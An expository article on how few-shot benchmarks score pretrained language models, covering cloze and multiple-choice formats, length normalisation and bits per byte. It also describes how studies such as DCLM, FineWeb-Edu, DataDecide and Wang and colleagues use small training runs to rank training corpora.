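# Few-shot benchmarks as measures of pretrained language models, and how the choice of training data changes their scores

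## What a few-shot test of a base model is, and how it is used to compare training data

A few-shot test measures how well a language model performs a task when given a few solved examples in its prompt and no further training. Researchers adopted this test for large language models in 2020. Developers now also use it to choose training data. They train copies of one model on different collections of text, give every copy the same tests, and prefer the collection whose model scores highest on average. They make this choice before an expensive training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of its 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million.

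A higher average score may mean that better text produced a better model. It may also come from luck, since two training runs on the same text give slightly different scores, or from the text's resemblance to the test questions.

### Base models and data recipes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large amount of text, and software adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Chat assistants are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and, in recent years, to reason at length before answering.

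*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "data recipe" for a training corpus together with the choices behind it, such as which sources and filters to use, how thoroughly to remove duplicates, and in what proportions to mix the data. For example, the web portion of Olmo 3's corpus began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rules against spam, adult content, non-English text and documents of extreme length left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, and another scored each one for quality so that the developers could favour the high-scoring ones.

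The data mixture sets each source's share of the training tokens. In Olmo 3's pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, web pages make up 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%, which leaves under 1% for typeset scientific papers and Wikipedia. A source's share need not be proportional to the amount of text it contains. Wikipedia made up 3% of the mixture for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Wikipedia is small, so training went through it 3.4 times, but training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

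Many developers add a shorter stage, called midtraining, on selected and often task-like data. Olmo 3's midtraining ran for 100 billion tokens and included mathematics problems, code and question-answer pairs. Ettinger and colleagues kept task-like data out of the main pretraining stage, partly because there was too little of it to matter at that scale and partly because its outsized effect on test results could hide differences between the other sources they wanted to compare.

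### Why the prompt contains solved examples

A base model given only a question may well continue with a second question or the opening of a forum thread, because these often follow questions on the web. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a short prompt alone can leave the intended task unclear to a base model, and that solved examples of the same task clear up the ambiguity.

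LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the missing last word of a passage, shows how much the prompt format can affect a score. A plain passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations. GPT-3 got 76.2% of plain passages right. When Brown and colleagues presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with several solved ones in front, its accuracy rose to 86.4%. With only one solved exercise, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than on plain passages, and the smallest model in the same family lost almost 20 points in the few-shot format. Few-shot scores therefore depend partly on the ability to pick up a format from examples, which is weaker in small models.

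The examples in a few-shot test do not change the model's weights. In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers train the model on thousands of examples of the task before testing it. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples in their few-shot tests, though five is now common. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its pretraining.

Multiple-choice questions come in two main forms. The prompt below is in cloze form. Its questions are invented for illustration, and its layout follows OLMES, a testing standard from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024). OLMES uses five solved examples, but two are enough to show the format.

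```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
Answer: carbon dioxide

Question: What pulls a dropped stone to the ground?
Answer: gravity

Question: A puddle dries up in the sun. What has the water become?
Answer:
```

The same test in multiple-choice form lists the options:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
 A. oxygen
 B. helium
 C. carbon dioxide
 D. hydrogen
Answer: C

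Question: What pulls a dropped stone to the ground?
 A. gravity
 B. friction
 C. magnetism
 D. air pressure
Answer: A

Question: A puddle dries up in the sun. What has the water become?
 A. ice
 B. water vapour
 C. snow
 D. oxygen
Answer:
```

In cloze form, the testing software appends the full text of each answer to the prompt in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to it. The prompt never lists the four options together, so this form cannot sensibly handle an option such as "none of the above". In multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options, the candidates are just the letters A to D, and the model has to connect the right answer with its letter. Cloze form is closer to ordinary text, and most corpus comparisons that train small models use it because those models often do no better than guessing in multiple-choice form.

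### From probabilities to a score

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write out the scoring procedure that most people had until then picked up informally. The software joins the prompt $x$ and one candidate answer $a$, made of tokens $a_1$ to $a_m$, and runs the model over the joined text once. That single pass yields the probability of every answer token given everything before it. The software takes natural logarithms and adds them up:

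$$\ell(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

The sum is the log-likelihood of the answer, measured in nats. It is zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer. The software computes it for each option and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's choice. In multiple-choice form, each candidate is normally a single-token letter, so one pass through the model scores them all.

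Suppose that in the puddle question "ice" scores −4.5 nats and "water vapour" −9.6, with snow and oxygen well behind by every measure. By raw log-likelihood, "ice" ranks first, with a probability of about 1.1%, roughly 160 times that of "water vapour". But raw log-likelihood tends to favour short answers whatever the question, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one.

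The common remedy is to divide each answer's log-probability by its length. "Ice" has 3 characters and "water vapour" has 12, which gives −1.5 and −0.8 per character, so the correct answer now has the higher score. OLMES also counts the space before the answer, which would make the lengths 4 and 13 but wouldn't change the order. Dividing by length changes the mark for this question even though the model and its probabilities are the same.

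Brown and colleagues divided each answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens for most tasks. The OLMES standard divides by the number of characters for MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA and the easier half of ARC. For the harder half of ARC, it uses normalisation by pointwise mutual information, which corrects for the fact that some answers are unusual phrases a model would rarely produce in any context. This method subtracts the log-likelihood that the same answer gets after a bare "Answer:" with no question. If "ice" scored −5.0 that way and "water vapour" −14.0, the question would have raised "ice" by 0.5 nats and "water vapour" by 4.4, so "water vapour" would again score higher.

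Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct answer highest. It has to be compared with chance, because a model that guesses at random gets $1/q$ of questions with $q$ options right on average, as *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) notes. Chance level is 25% with four options and 50% with two. An accuracy of 45% on a four-option test is therefore a greater achievement than 60% on a two-option test, because 45% is over a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score, while 60% is only a fifth of the way.

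Accuracy also throws information away. A question counts as 0 or 1, so the probability of a correct answer can climb steadily through training without any effect on the score until it overtakes the wrong answers. Bits per byte keeps that information. For a correct answer $a^*$ that takes up $B$ bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ell(a^* \mid x)}{B \ln 2}$$

where dividing by $\ln 2$ turns nats into bits. Each character of "water vapour" takes one byte, so the answer costs 9.6 / (12 × 0.693), or about 1.15 bits per byte. Lower is better. The wrong options drop out altogether, which means that a model can improve its bits per byte while it still prefers "ice". The measure originally described whole documents, and Biderman and colleagues value it because it does not depend on how a particular model cuts text into tokens. Ettinger and colleagues apply it to correct answers when they test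 small models, whose accuracy on mathematics and code would be indistinguishable from guessing.

In some tests, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. The software then compares the final number or word with the reference answer, or runs the code the model wrote.

### What the benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | Content | Answer | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | One of four options | Knowledge; several steps in some mathematics and science subjects |
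| ARC | School science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | Usually one of four | Science knowledge, at times with a step of inference |
| HellaSwag | The opening of a story or set of instructions, to be matched with its ending | One of four | Plausible continuation |
| PIQA | A practical goal and two ways to reach it | One of two | Everyday physical knowledge |
| WinoGrande | A sentence with a gap that one of two nouns fills | One of two | Everyday knowledge about what a word refers to |
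| SocialIQA | A social situation and a question about motives, feelings or what happens next | One of three | Plausible continuation |
| LAMBADA | A passage without its last word | The word | Continuation over a long context |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | Short free text | Factual knowledge |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems in words | A number | Several steps |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | A number or expression | Several steps, plus mathematical knowledge |
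| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 kinds of puzzle, such as following objects as people swap them | An option or short text | Several steps in most of the tasks |
| HumanEval | 164 Python functions to write from a description | Code that passes tests | Several steps, plus knowledge of programming |

Only some of these benchmarks require multi-step reasoning, though the literature calls nearly all of them "reasoning benchmarks". A GSM8K-style problem might ask how much money a baker takes in by selling 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at £2 each. The solver works out 24 afternoon loaves, then 36 loaves in total, then £72, and each step uses the one before. In HellaSwag, the solver picks the ending that fits a passage, which involves no chain of intermediate results. Its makers selected wrong endings that are hard for language models to reject, but people still get 95.6%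 right. The scoring reinforces the difference, because a base model can write down its working before the final answer in GSM8K but not in a likelihood-scored test such as HellaSwag.

Sources group benchmarks differently. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to model training from October 2025, lists HellaSwag and WinoGrande under common-sense reasoning. Brown and colleagues had earlier grouped HellaSwag with LAMBADA as a completion task. *Nexus* (2026) applies "reasoning" only to BBH and a set of graduate-level science questions, and counts MMLU as general knowledge.

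Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 published models and grouped together the tests that rank models in similar ways. Their final grouping averages HellaSwag and WinoGrande with LAMBADA and several sets of factual questions, and puts GSM8K and MATH in a separate group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they moved some tests by hand to give each group a consistent format, but it fits with what the questions look like. When a corpus raises a "reasoning average" built from HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, the gain is mostly in everyday knowledge and plausible continuation.

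### From GPT-3 to suites for ranking corpora

Before GPT-3, researchers normally fine-tuned a model on each test's own training set. Brown and colleagues instead tested a single model, without fine-tuning it, on more than two dozen datasets. They put zero, one or many examples in the prompt and chose among answer options by the likelihood the model assigned to each. They described most of their set-up carefully but released no code, so other researchers had to rebuild it, and their versions differed slightly.

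In response, research groups built shared evaluation software. EleutherAI, a non-profit, built the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs a large collection of tests on any model through one interface. Stanford's HELM and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard served similar purposes. Even so, Biderman and colleagues recount that three implementations of MMLU gave the same models different scores and ranked them differently. In 2024, OLMES went further by fixing the exact prompts, examples and normalisation for ten multiple-choice tests.

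Around the same time, developers began using the tests to choose training data, as they do now. The teams that built two large web corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, selected tests that gave a usable signal for small models and ranked candidate corpora by the scores. Later test suites were designed for this purpose. The suite used to develop Olmo 3 has 43 tasks, with an easier section for models of up to about a billion parameters and four held-out benchmarks, including BBH, that the developers kept out of their decisions until the end.

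Likelihood scoring is more practical for developers than for outsiders because it requires a model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. A developer comparing training corpora has full access to every model being tested.

### How developers compare corpora

Comparing the training losses of two models does not show which was trained on the better corpus. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token of the training text, so each model's loss is measured on different text, and some text is easier to predict. Hugging Face gives the example that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on general web pages, but that does not make it more capable. In the extreme case, a model trained on one sentence repeated endlessly would reach a loss near zero but learn only that sentence.

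If a developer measures both models' loss on the same unseen text, the result depends on the text chosen. Encyclopaedia articles, for example, will favour a model trained on a corpus rich in them. Few-shot tests have the same weakness, since a test is also a particular sample of text, but developers accept them because the questions are closer to what they want a model to do. An average loss can also hide a change in one ability, such as mathematics. Loss is an incomplete guide even when the training data are the same. *Nexus* describes a training method whose models reach nearly the same pretraining loss as the baseline but score better on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code.

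So developers usually compare datasets by training a model on each and testing the results. They change only the data between runs, keeping the same architecture, model size, tokenizer, number of training tokens, and training algorithm settings. For small-scale experiments, Hugging Face trains a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on eight H100 processors. It tests each model in cloze form, using 1,000 questions per benchmark to save time. During the development of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, experiments and debugging took 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

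Magnusson and colleagues carried out the procedure on a much larger scale. They trained models on 25 data recipes, which included well-known corpora, versions of them without code or without Reddit, versions with stricter quality filters, and blends of two corpora in different ratios. With 14 model sizes and three random seeds per recipe, they trained 1,050 models in total. They ranked the recipes by the average accuracy of the one-billion-parameter models on the ten OLMES tests, all in cloze form. None of the ten mainly tests multi-step inference. That is sensible for models of this size, because their scores on harder tests would be mostly noise, but it limits what can be concluded from the ranking about mathematics or code.

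The way scores are averaged can change which corpus ranks higher. In an invented example, a model trained on corpus A scores 45% on ARC and 72% on PIQA, and one trained on corpus B scores 40% and 76%. The plain average is higher for A, at 58.5% against 58.0%. Each score $y$ can instead be rescaled against its chance level $b$, as $(y-b)/(1-b)$, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Corpus A then gets 0.27 and 0.44, an average of 0.35, while corpus B gets 0.20 and 0.52, a higher average of 0.36. The order changes because rescaling gives more weight to a point gained on a two-option test such as PIQA. Qian and colleagues list this and several other ways of putting tests on a common scale. They also distinguish a mean over all tasks from a mean over categories of task, which stops a category with many tests from dominating.

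The same issue arises within MMLU. Gu and colleagues average the accuracies of its 57 subjects, so that a small subject counts as much as a large one, and find that this rarely makes much difference. Biderman and colleagues consider the average over all questions correct and say the choice changes the score by several percentage points. Either method is defensible within one comparison, provided that it is used for every model.

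Finally, the developer applies the result from the small proxy model to the larger target model, assuming that the corpus that scores best at small scale will also score best at large scale. Hugging Face's developers feel safe ruling out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but if it helps, they want to see the gain persist over a reasonably long training run before they trust it.

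## Experiments that train the same model on different corpora

Two projects from 2024 showed how much the choice of web text alone can change few-shot scores. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, a testbed for comparing training corpora, built around a common pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. The team ran 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) trained more than 70 models, most of them with 1.7 billion parameters, while building FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. In both projects, the corpus whose models scored best was made by rating every document with a quality classifier and keeping only the highest-rated ones.

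### How the quality filters work

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of text to keep and half examples of text to discard. The examples to keep came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with responses, and from highly rated posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people answer questions in simple terms. The examples to discard were random web pages that had already passed basic rules against spam and repetition. The classifier is a very simple fastText model that scores a page by the words and two-word sequences in it. The team kept the top 10% of documents and called the result DCLM-Baseline.

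The researchers made these choices by comparing benchmark scores. Their main measure, CORE, averages 22 tests, including HellaSwag and both halves of ARC, with each score rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. At 1.4 billion parameters, a model trained on text without a quality filter scored 27.5, and one trained on the fastText selection scored 30.2. More elaborate methods scored lower than fastText. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6, and keeping the pages that other pages are most likely to link to gave 26.1, lower than using no filter.

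The examples given to the classifier mattered a great deal. In a set of runs with 6.9-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues varied only these examples and the share of documents kept:

| Examples of text to keep | Share kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
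| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, roughly as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |

MMLU was of little use for comparing these options, because most of the scores lie within two or three points of the 25% expected from guessing. CORE separated the options much better. The winning examples are largely questions and requests with answers, and many of the tests are also questions, which may partly explain why those examples won. Li and colleagues found that people's ratings of page quality had only limited value for identifying good training data, so these ratings were a poor substitute for training runs.

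Penedo and colleagues instead built their filter by having Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large chat model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Points were added one at a time, the first for any information relevant to education and the fourth for resembling a textbook chapter or tutorial, for instance with exercises and solutions. The prompt focused on usefulness for school pupils because the team did not want the model to favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over all of FineWeb would have taken too much computation, so the team trained a small model on 410,000 of the ratings to imitate them and ran the small model over the dataset. This still took 6,000 processor-hours. They kept the pages rated 3 or more, which removed 92% of the text according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's own web report on the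 project. The remaining 1.3 trillion tokens are FineWeb-Edu.

Benchmarks had already shaped FineWeb before this last step. Penedo and colleagues picked eight tests on which small models scored above chance, improved steadily during training and varied little between runs, then looked for processing rules that raised the scores. Models trained on C4, an older and smaller web corpus, were still ahead on HellaSwag, so the team tried C4's rules on their own text. The single rule that raised the HellaSwag score most deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, but the team rejected it because it removed about 30% of the tokens. They adopted C4's other rules, then tested 16 of their own and adopted three. The models' average scores in these tests all fell between 42.0% and 42.9%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so repeated runs are very important in this kind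 of work.

A corpus developed in this way will do well on the chosen tests partly because its developers kept whatever raised the scores. Li and colleagues checked for a separate problem, test questions copied into the training text. They searched DCLM-Baseline for pages containing an MMLU or HellaSwag question together with one of its answer options, deleted the matching passages and retrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% and its HellaSwag score from 77.9% to 78.4%. Copied questions are therefore unlikely to explain the corpus's high scores on these two tests, although a search for matching strings can miss reworded questions.

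### Gains on MMLU and ARC, losses on HellaSwag

Penedo and colleagues tested the effect of filtering for educational content by training one 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and another on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu, the filtered version. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the other model, and 57% on ARC, compared with 46%. Chance is 25% on both tests, so its margin over guessing was about 50% larger on each. But Hugging Face reports that it scored slightly lower on HellaSwag.

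A stricter filter made the pattern stronger, so the drop was not an accident of one run. In shorter runs on 8 billion tokens, raising the threshold above 3 further improved scores on knowledge-heavy tests but significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. The team chose 3 as a compromise. Another developer with the same classifier and results could reasonably have chosen a different threshold, depending on which tests they cared about.

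The contents of the two corpora may explain these results. Penedo and colleagues sorted samples of both by topic and found that the filter favoured education, history and culture over entertainment, business and travel. They also measured how well the two models predicted various kinds of text, using perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better). The FineWeb-Edu model had lower perplexity on arXiv research papers, at 23.4 against 32.3. The FineWeb model had lower perplexity on Reddit posts, at 23.8 against 29.9, and on ordinary web pages, at 14.5 against 18.3. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, and HellaSwag describes everyday activities, so a filter that selects school-like pages gives the model more text like the exams and less like HellaSwag. The higher MMLU score may well reflect real knowledge, since the pages contain facts tested in the exams.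 However, a developer who looked only at HellaSwag would have concluded that the filter made the corpus slightly worse.

Li and colleagues then compared the two filtered corpora directly by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on each:

| Corpus | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
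| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

At the larger budget, the choice of corpus changed the MMLU score by 13.5 points. Training on DCLM-Baseline also gave better results with half the tokens than training on FineWeb-Edu did with all of them, so on these measures the better text more than halved the computation needed. These effects are far too large to plausibly come from a lucky run. The MMLU scores can't be compared with those of Penedo and colleagues, whose much smaller model scored 37% after training on FineWeb-Edu, because the two teams used different testing software.

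The value of a source also depends on what else is in the corpus. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code, research papers and posts from the question site Stack Exchange. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text came from DCLM-Baseline.

### How often small models pick the right corpus

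Both teams made most of their choices with small models and expected the results to hold for large ones. Li and colleagues tested this on ten ways of curating data. The correlation with scores at 6.9 billion parameters was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters, 0.96 at 1.4 billion and 0.98 at 2.8 billion. However, a few very bad corpora that score badly at every size can make the correlation high even if small models don't reliably rank the better corpora.

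Magnusson and colleagues directly measured decisions between training-data recipes, using DataDecide models in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest. At that size, the team ran all three random seeds to the end and treats their average score as the recipe's true score. For smaller models, it stopped the repeat runs early to save money. The project still took about 820,000 processor-hours.

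Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of recipes that the small models put in the same order as the large ones. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the true scores of recipes A and B, and $\hat{y}_A$ and $\hat{y}_B$ are the predictions from small models, then

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

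where the bracket counts as 1 if the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. In an invented example with four corpora, small models score 40, 38, 37 and 35 on corpora W, X, Y and Z, and large models score 52, 49, 50 and 46. Four corpora make six pairs. The small models get five of them right and wrongly put X ahead of Y, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%. Statisticians more often use Kendall's tau, which subtracts the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones. Without ties, it equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1, which is 0.67 here.

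Ranking the 25 recipes by the scores of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, which means roughly 240 of the 300 pairs were ordered correctly and Kendall's tau is about 0.6. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a run at this size takes about 2% of the compute of a full-size one, so small runs are an efficient way to rule out weak recipes. The 80% figure is less reassuring for a choice between the two best, because decision accuracy weights all pairs equally and the mistakes are likely to fall mostly between recipes with similar scores, where a wrong choice also makes the least difference.

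The 80% is for the average of the ten OLMES tests, and results vary widely between tests. Models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation rank the recipes well on ARC Easy. MMLU and ARC Challenge also take little computation to predict. On HellaSwag, small models don't help predict the ranking until they reach a certain amount of computation, after which their decision accuracy rises steadily. SocialIQA is hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, only partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models predicted the better recipe more often than guessing would.

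A test can rank data recipes reliably if its scores vary little from one run to the next or if the recipes' scores lie far apart. The signal-to-noise ratio is based on dividing the spread between recipes by the variation between runs. At 150 million parameters, MMLU scores vary little between runs, and ARC Easy scores differ widely between recipes. Even at a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some recipes on most tasks.

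### Crossovers and scaling laws

A developer who ranks corpora using models of one small size assumes that the order will be the same for larger models. Suppose corpus A leads corpus B by 38% to 36% at 150 million parameters, but B leads by 51% to 49% at a billion. A developer who relied on the smaller models would choose the wrong corpus for the billion-parameter model, however precisely they measured the scores.

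A scaling law might foresee this. The developer trains models of several sizes on each recipe, fits a curve to the results and reads off the expected score at the target size. The version that Magnusson and colleagues used as their default has two steps:

$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

The first equation predicts a model's loss $L$ on the test from the training computation $C$. The loss falls as $C$ grows but never goes below $E$. The second equation converts the loss into an accuracy along an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat for models that score close to chance and flat again near the top. The other letters are constants fitted for each recipe.

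Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants, and none led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at one size with the same computing budget. The default variant's predictions of accuracy at a billion parameters were off by 3.1 points on average, even when it could use every smaller size. That error may be acceptable for forecasting how good a model will be, but it makes the predictions useless for choosing between recipes a point apart unless the errors on both are similar. A more flexible variant, with five constants in the first step, was off by 65 points on average.

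Ranking corpora at a single model size works, which implies that relatively few crossovers affect the final order. Magnusson and colleagues did observe frequent crossovers, but they found it hard to tell real ones from random variation in the scores. A better scaling law could still outperform single-size ranking, because crossovers don't limit it in the same way.

### Likelihood measures, code and mathematics

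Small models often fail the harder tests outright, and then accuracy can't separate good data recipes from bad ones. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried several measures that use the probabilities models assign to the answers. The table below applies these measures, without the correction for answer length, to one invented four-option question and two models trained on different data recipes.

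| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 3% | 5% |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 2% | 4% |
| Total probability of all four options | 7% | 13% |
| Correct answer's share of that total | 29% | 31% |
| Margin over the likeliest wrong answer | −1 point | −1 point |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |

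Both models get the question wrong, so they have the same accuracy on it. Model B gives the correct answer twice the probability that model A does, but it also roughly doubles the probabilities of the wrong answers, so the correct answer's share of the total and its margin hardly change.

At most small model sizes, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all options predicted which data recipe would score best at a billion parameters at least as well as any other measure. They improved predictions on five of the ten tests. Measures that penalise wrong answers behaved much like accuracy and became useful only as the models grew. Over the last tenfold increase in computation before the target, accuracy and these similar measures tended to become better predictors than the two raw probabilities. Bits per byte is like the raw probabilities, since it does not penalise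 wrong answers either.

The total goes up when a model assigns more probability to wrong answers, so it seems odd that it works at all. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect exposure to the subject of the test, because a model trained on a lot of school science assigns more probability to every science-like answer, including the wrong ones. If they are right, much of the difference between recipes at these sizes is in how much exposure their models have had to the kind of text in the test. That exposure did predict later accuracy, so it is more than a superficial match, but a developer would also increase it by choosing training text that resembles the benchmark.

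The gain was largest on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python programming problems. Ranking small models by the share of problems they solved gave decisions little better than chance. Ranking them by the probability they assigned to the correct solution raised decision accuracy to about 80%, still measured against the accuracy of the billion-parameter models. Across MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two code tests, raw probabilities correctly predicted more than 80% of decisions with 0.01% of the target's computation, roughly the amount used by a model with ten million parameters.

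On GSM8K and a set of harder mathematics problems, however, decision accuracy stayed close to 50% whichever measure was applied to the small models. It exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also redefined the better large model as the one that gave the correct answer a higher probability, whether or not it could solve the problem. Small models probably couldn't predict the original ranking because billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that the ranking is mostly noise. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target is justified.

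This limits claims that a data recipe improves reasoning. An average over the ten OLMES tests measures little of a model's ability to solve multi-step problems. The probability that small models assign to correct mathematical solutions predicts the probability that larger models assign to them, but DataDecide provides no evidence that a higher probability leads to more solved problems. There is such evidence for code, at least up to a billion parameters. Models trained on the DCLM corpus did very well on general tests, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that these models are weaker at code and mathematics, and they added separate collections of both for their largest run.

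### How the learning rate can reverse the order

All these experiments hold the training settings fixed so that only the data differ. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Two of Li and colleagues' comparisons happen to illustrate its importance. In the first, which compared filters, the model trained on the best filter's selection scored 41.0 on CORE and 29.2% on MMLU. In the second, a later comparison with FineWeb-Edu, the same filter, model size and number of tokens gave 44.1 and 38.3%. Between the two, they raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 and reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. They also changed how they removed duplicates, but in a separate test that changed CORE by no more than 0.2 points. So most of the nine-point rise in MMLU probably came from the training settings.

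Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small change in learning rate can reverse which of two corpora gives better results. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 125-million-parameter model, on DCLM-Baseline and on a variant with a stricter rule against repetition. The usual rule removes a page if more than 15% of its characters lie in repeated five-word sequences. The variant lowers that limit to 8%, with similar cuts to the limits for longer sequences. (Wang and colleagues call this deduplication, though it concerns repetition within a page, not copies of whole pages.) The original corpus gave better results at the lower of two similar, reasonable learning rates, and the stricter variant did at the slightly higher one. The order reversed in both the loss on unseen text and the average accuracy on five few-shot tests, with three seeds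 for each run.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the loss on the validation text, which is text set aside for checking the model. The step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell$, and the validation loss changes by approximately

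$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \underbrace{\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell}_{a} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \underbrace{\nabla\ell^{T} H\, \nabla\ell}_{b}$$

Here $a$ measures alignment, or how much the direction that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the validation loss, so $b$ measures how sharply that loss curves along the step. If the loss curves upwards, a long step overshoots and loses some of the benefit. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so it hardly matters at low rates but can outweigh the first at high ones.

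In an invented example, one corpus has alignment $a = 1.0$ and curvature $b = 20$, and another has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 10$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first corpus is better because it lowers the validation loss by 0.0090, compared with 0.0085 for the second. At 0.04, the second is better, with a drop of 0.028 compared with 0.024. The order changes at $\eta = 2(a_1-a_2)/(b_1-b_2)$, which is 0.02 here. The closer two corpora are in alignment, the lower the learning rate at which curvature can reverse their order.

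Real training takes thousands of steps with a more complicated update rule, so this is an intuition and not a proof. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for random-feature models, which are very simple networks in which only the output layer is trained. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets rank, with high probability, in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide network. For real language models, they added up the alignment term over the first 2,000 steps of small runs. Even at high learning rates, this sum had a correlation of about 0.88 with the loss of well-tuned larger models, while the small models' own losses had a correlation below 0.4. This supports the idea that alignment is the part of the signal that carries over to larger models.

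The remedy is to train small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. This is too slow for training a finished model, but the small models are used only to rank the corpora. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 23 recipes. Ten were different mixtures from the Pile, an older collection of text from many sources, and the others were three well-known web corpora, six blends of higher-rated and lower-rated web text, and four variants of DCLM-Baseline with stricter repetition rules. For the larger models, they tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe, as a developer would before an expensive run. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

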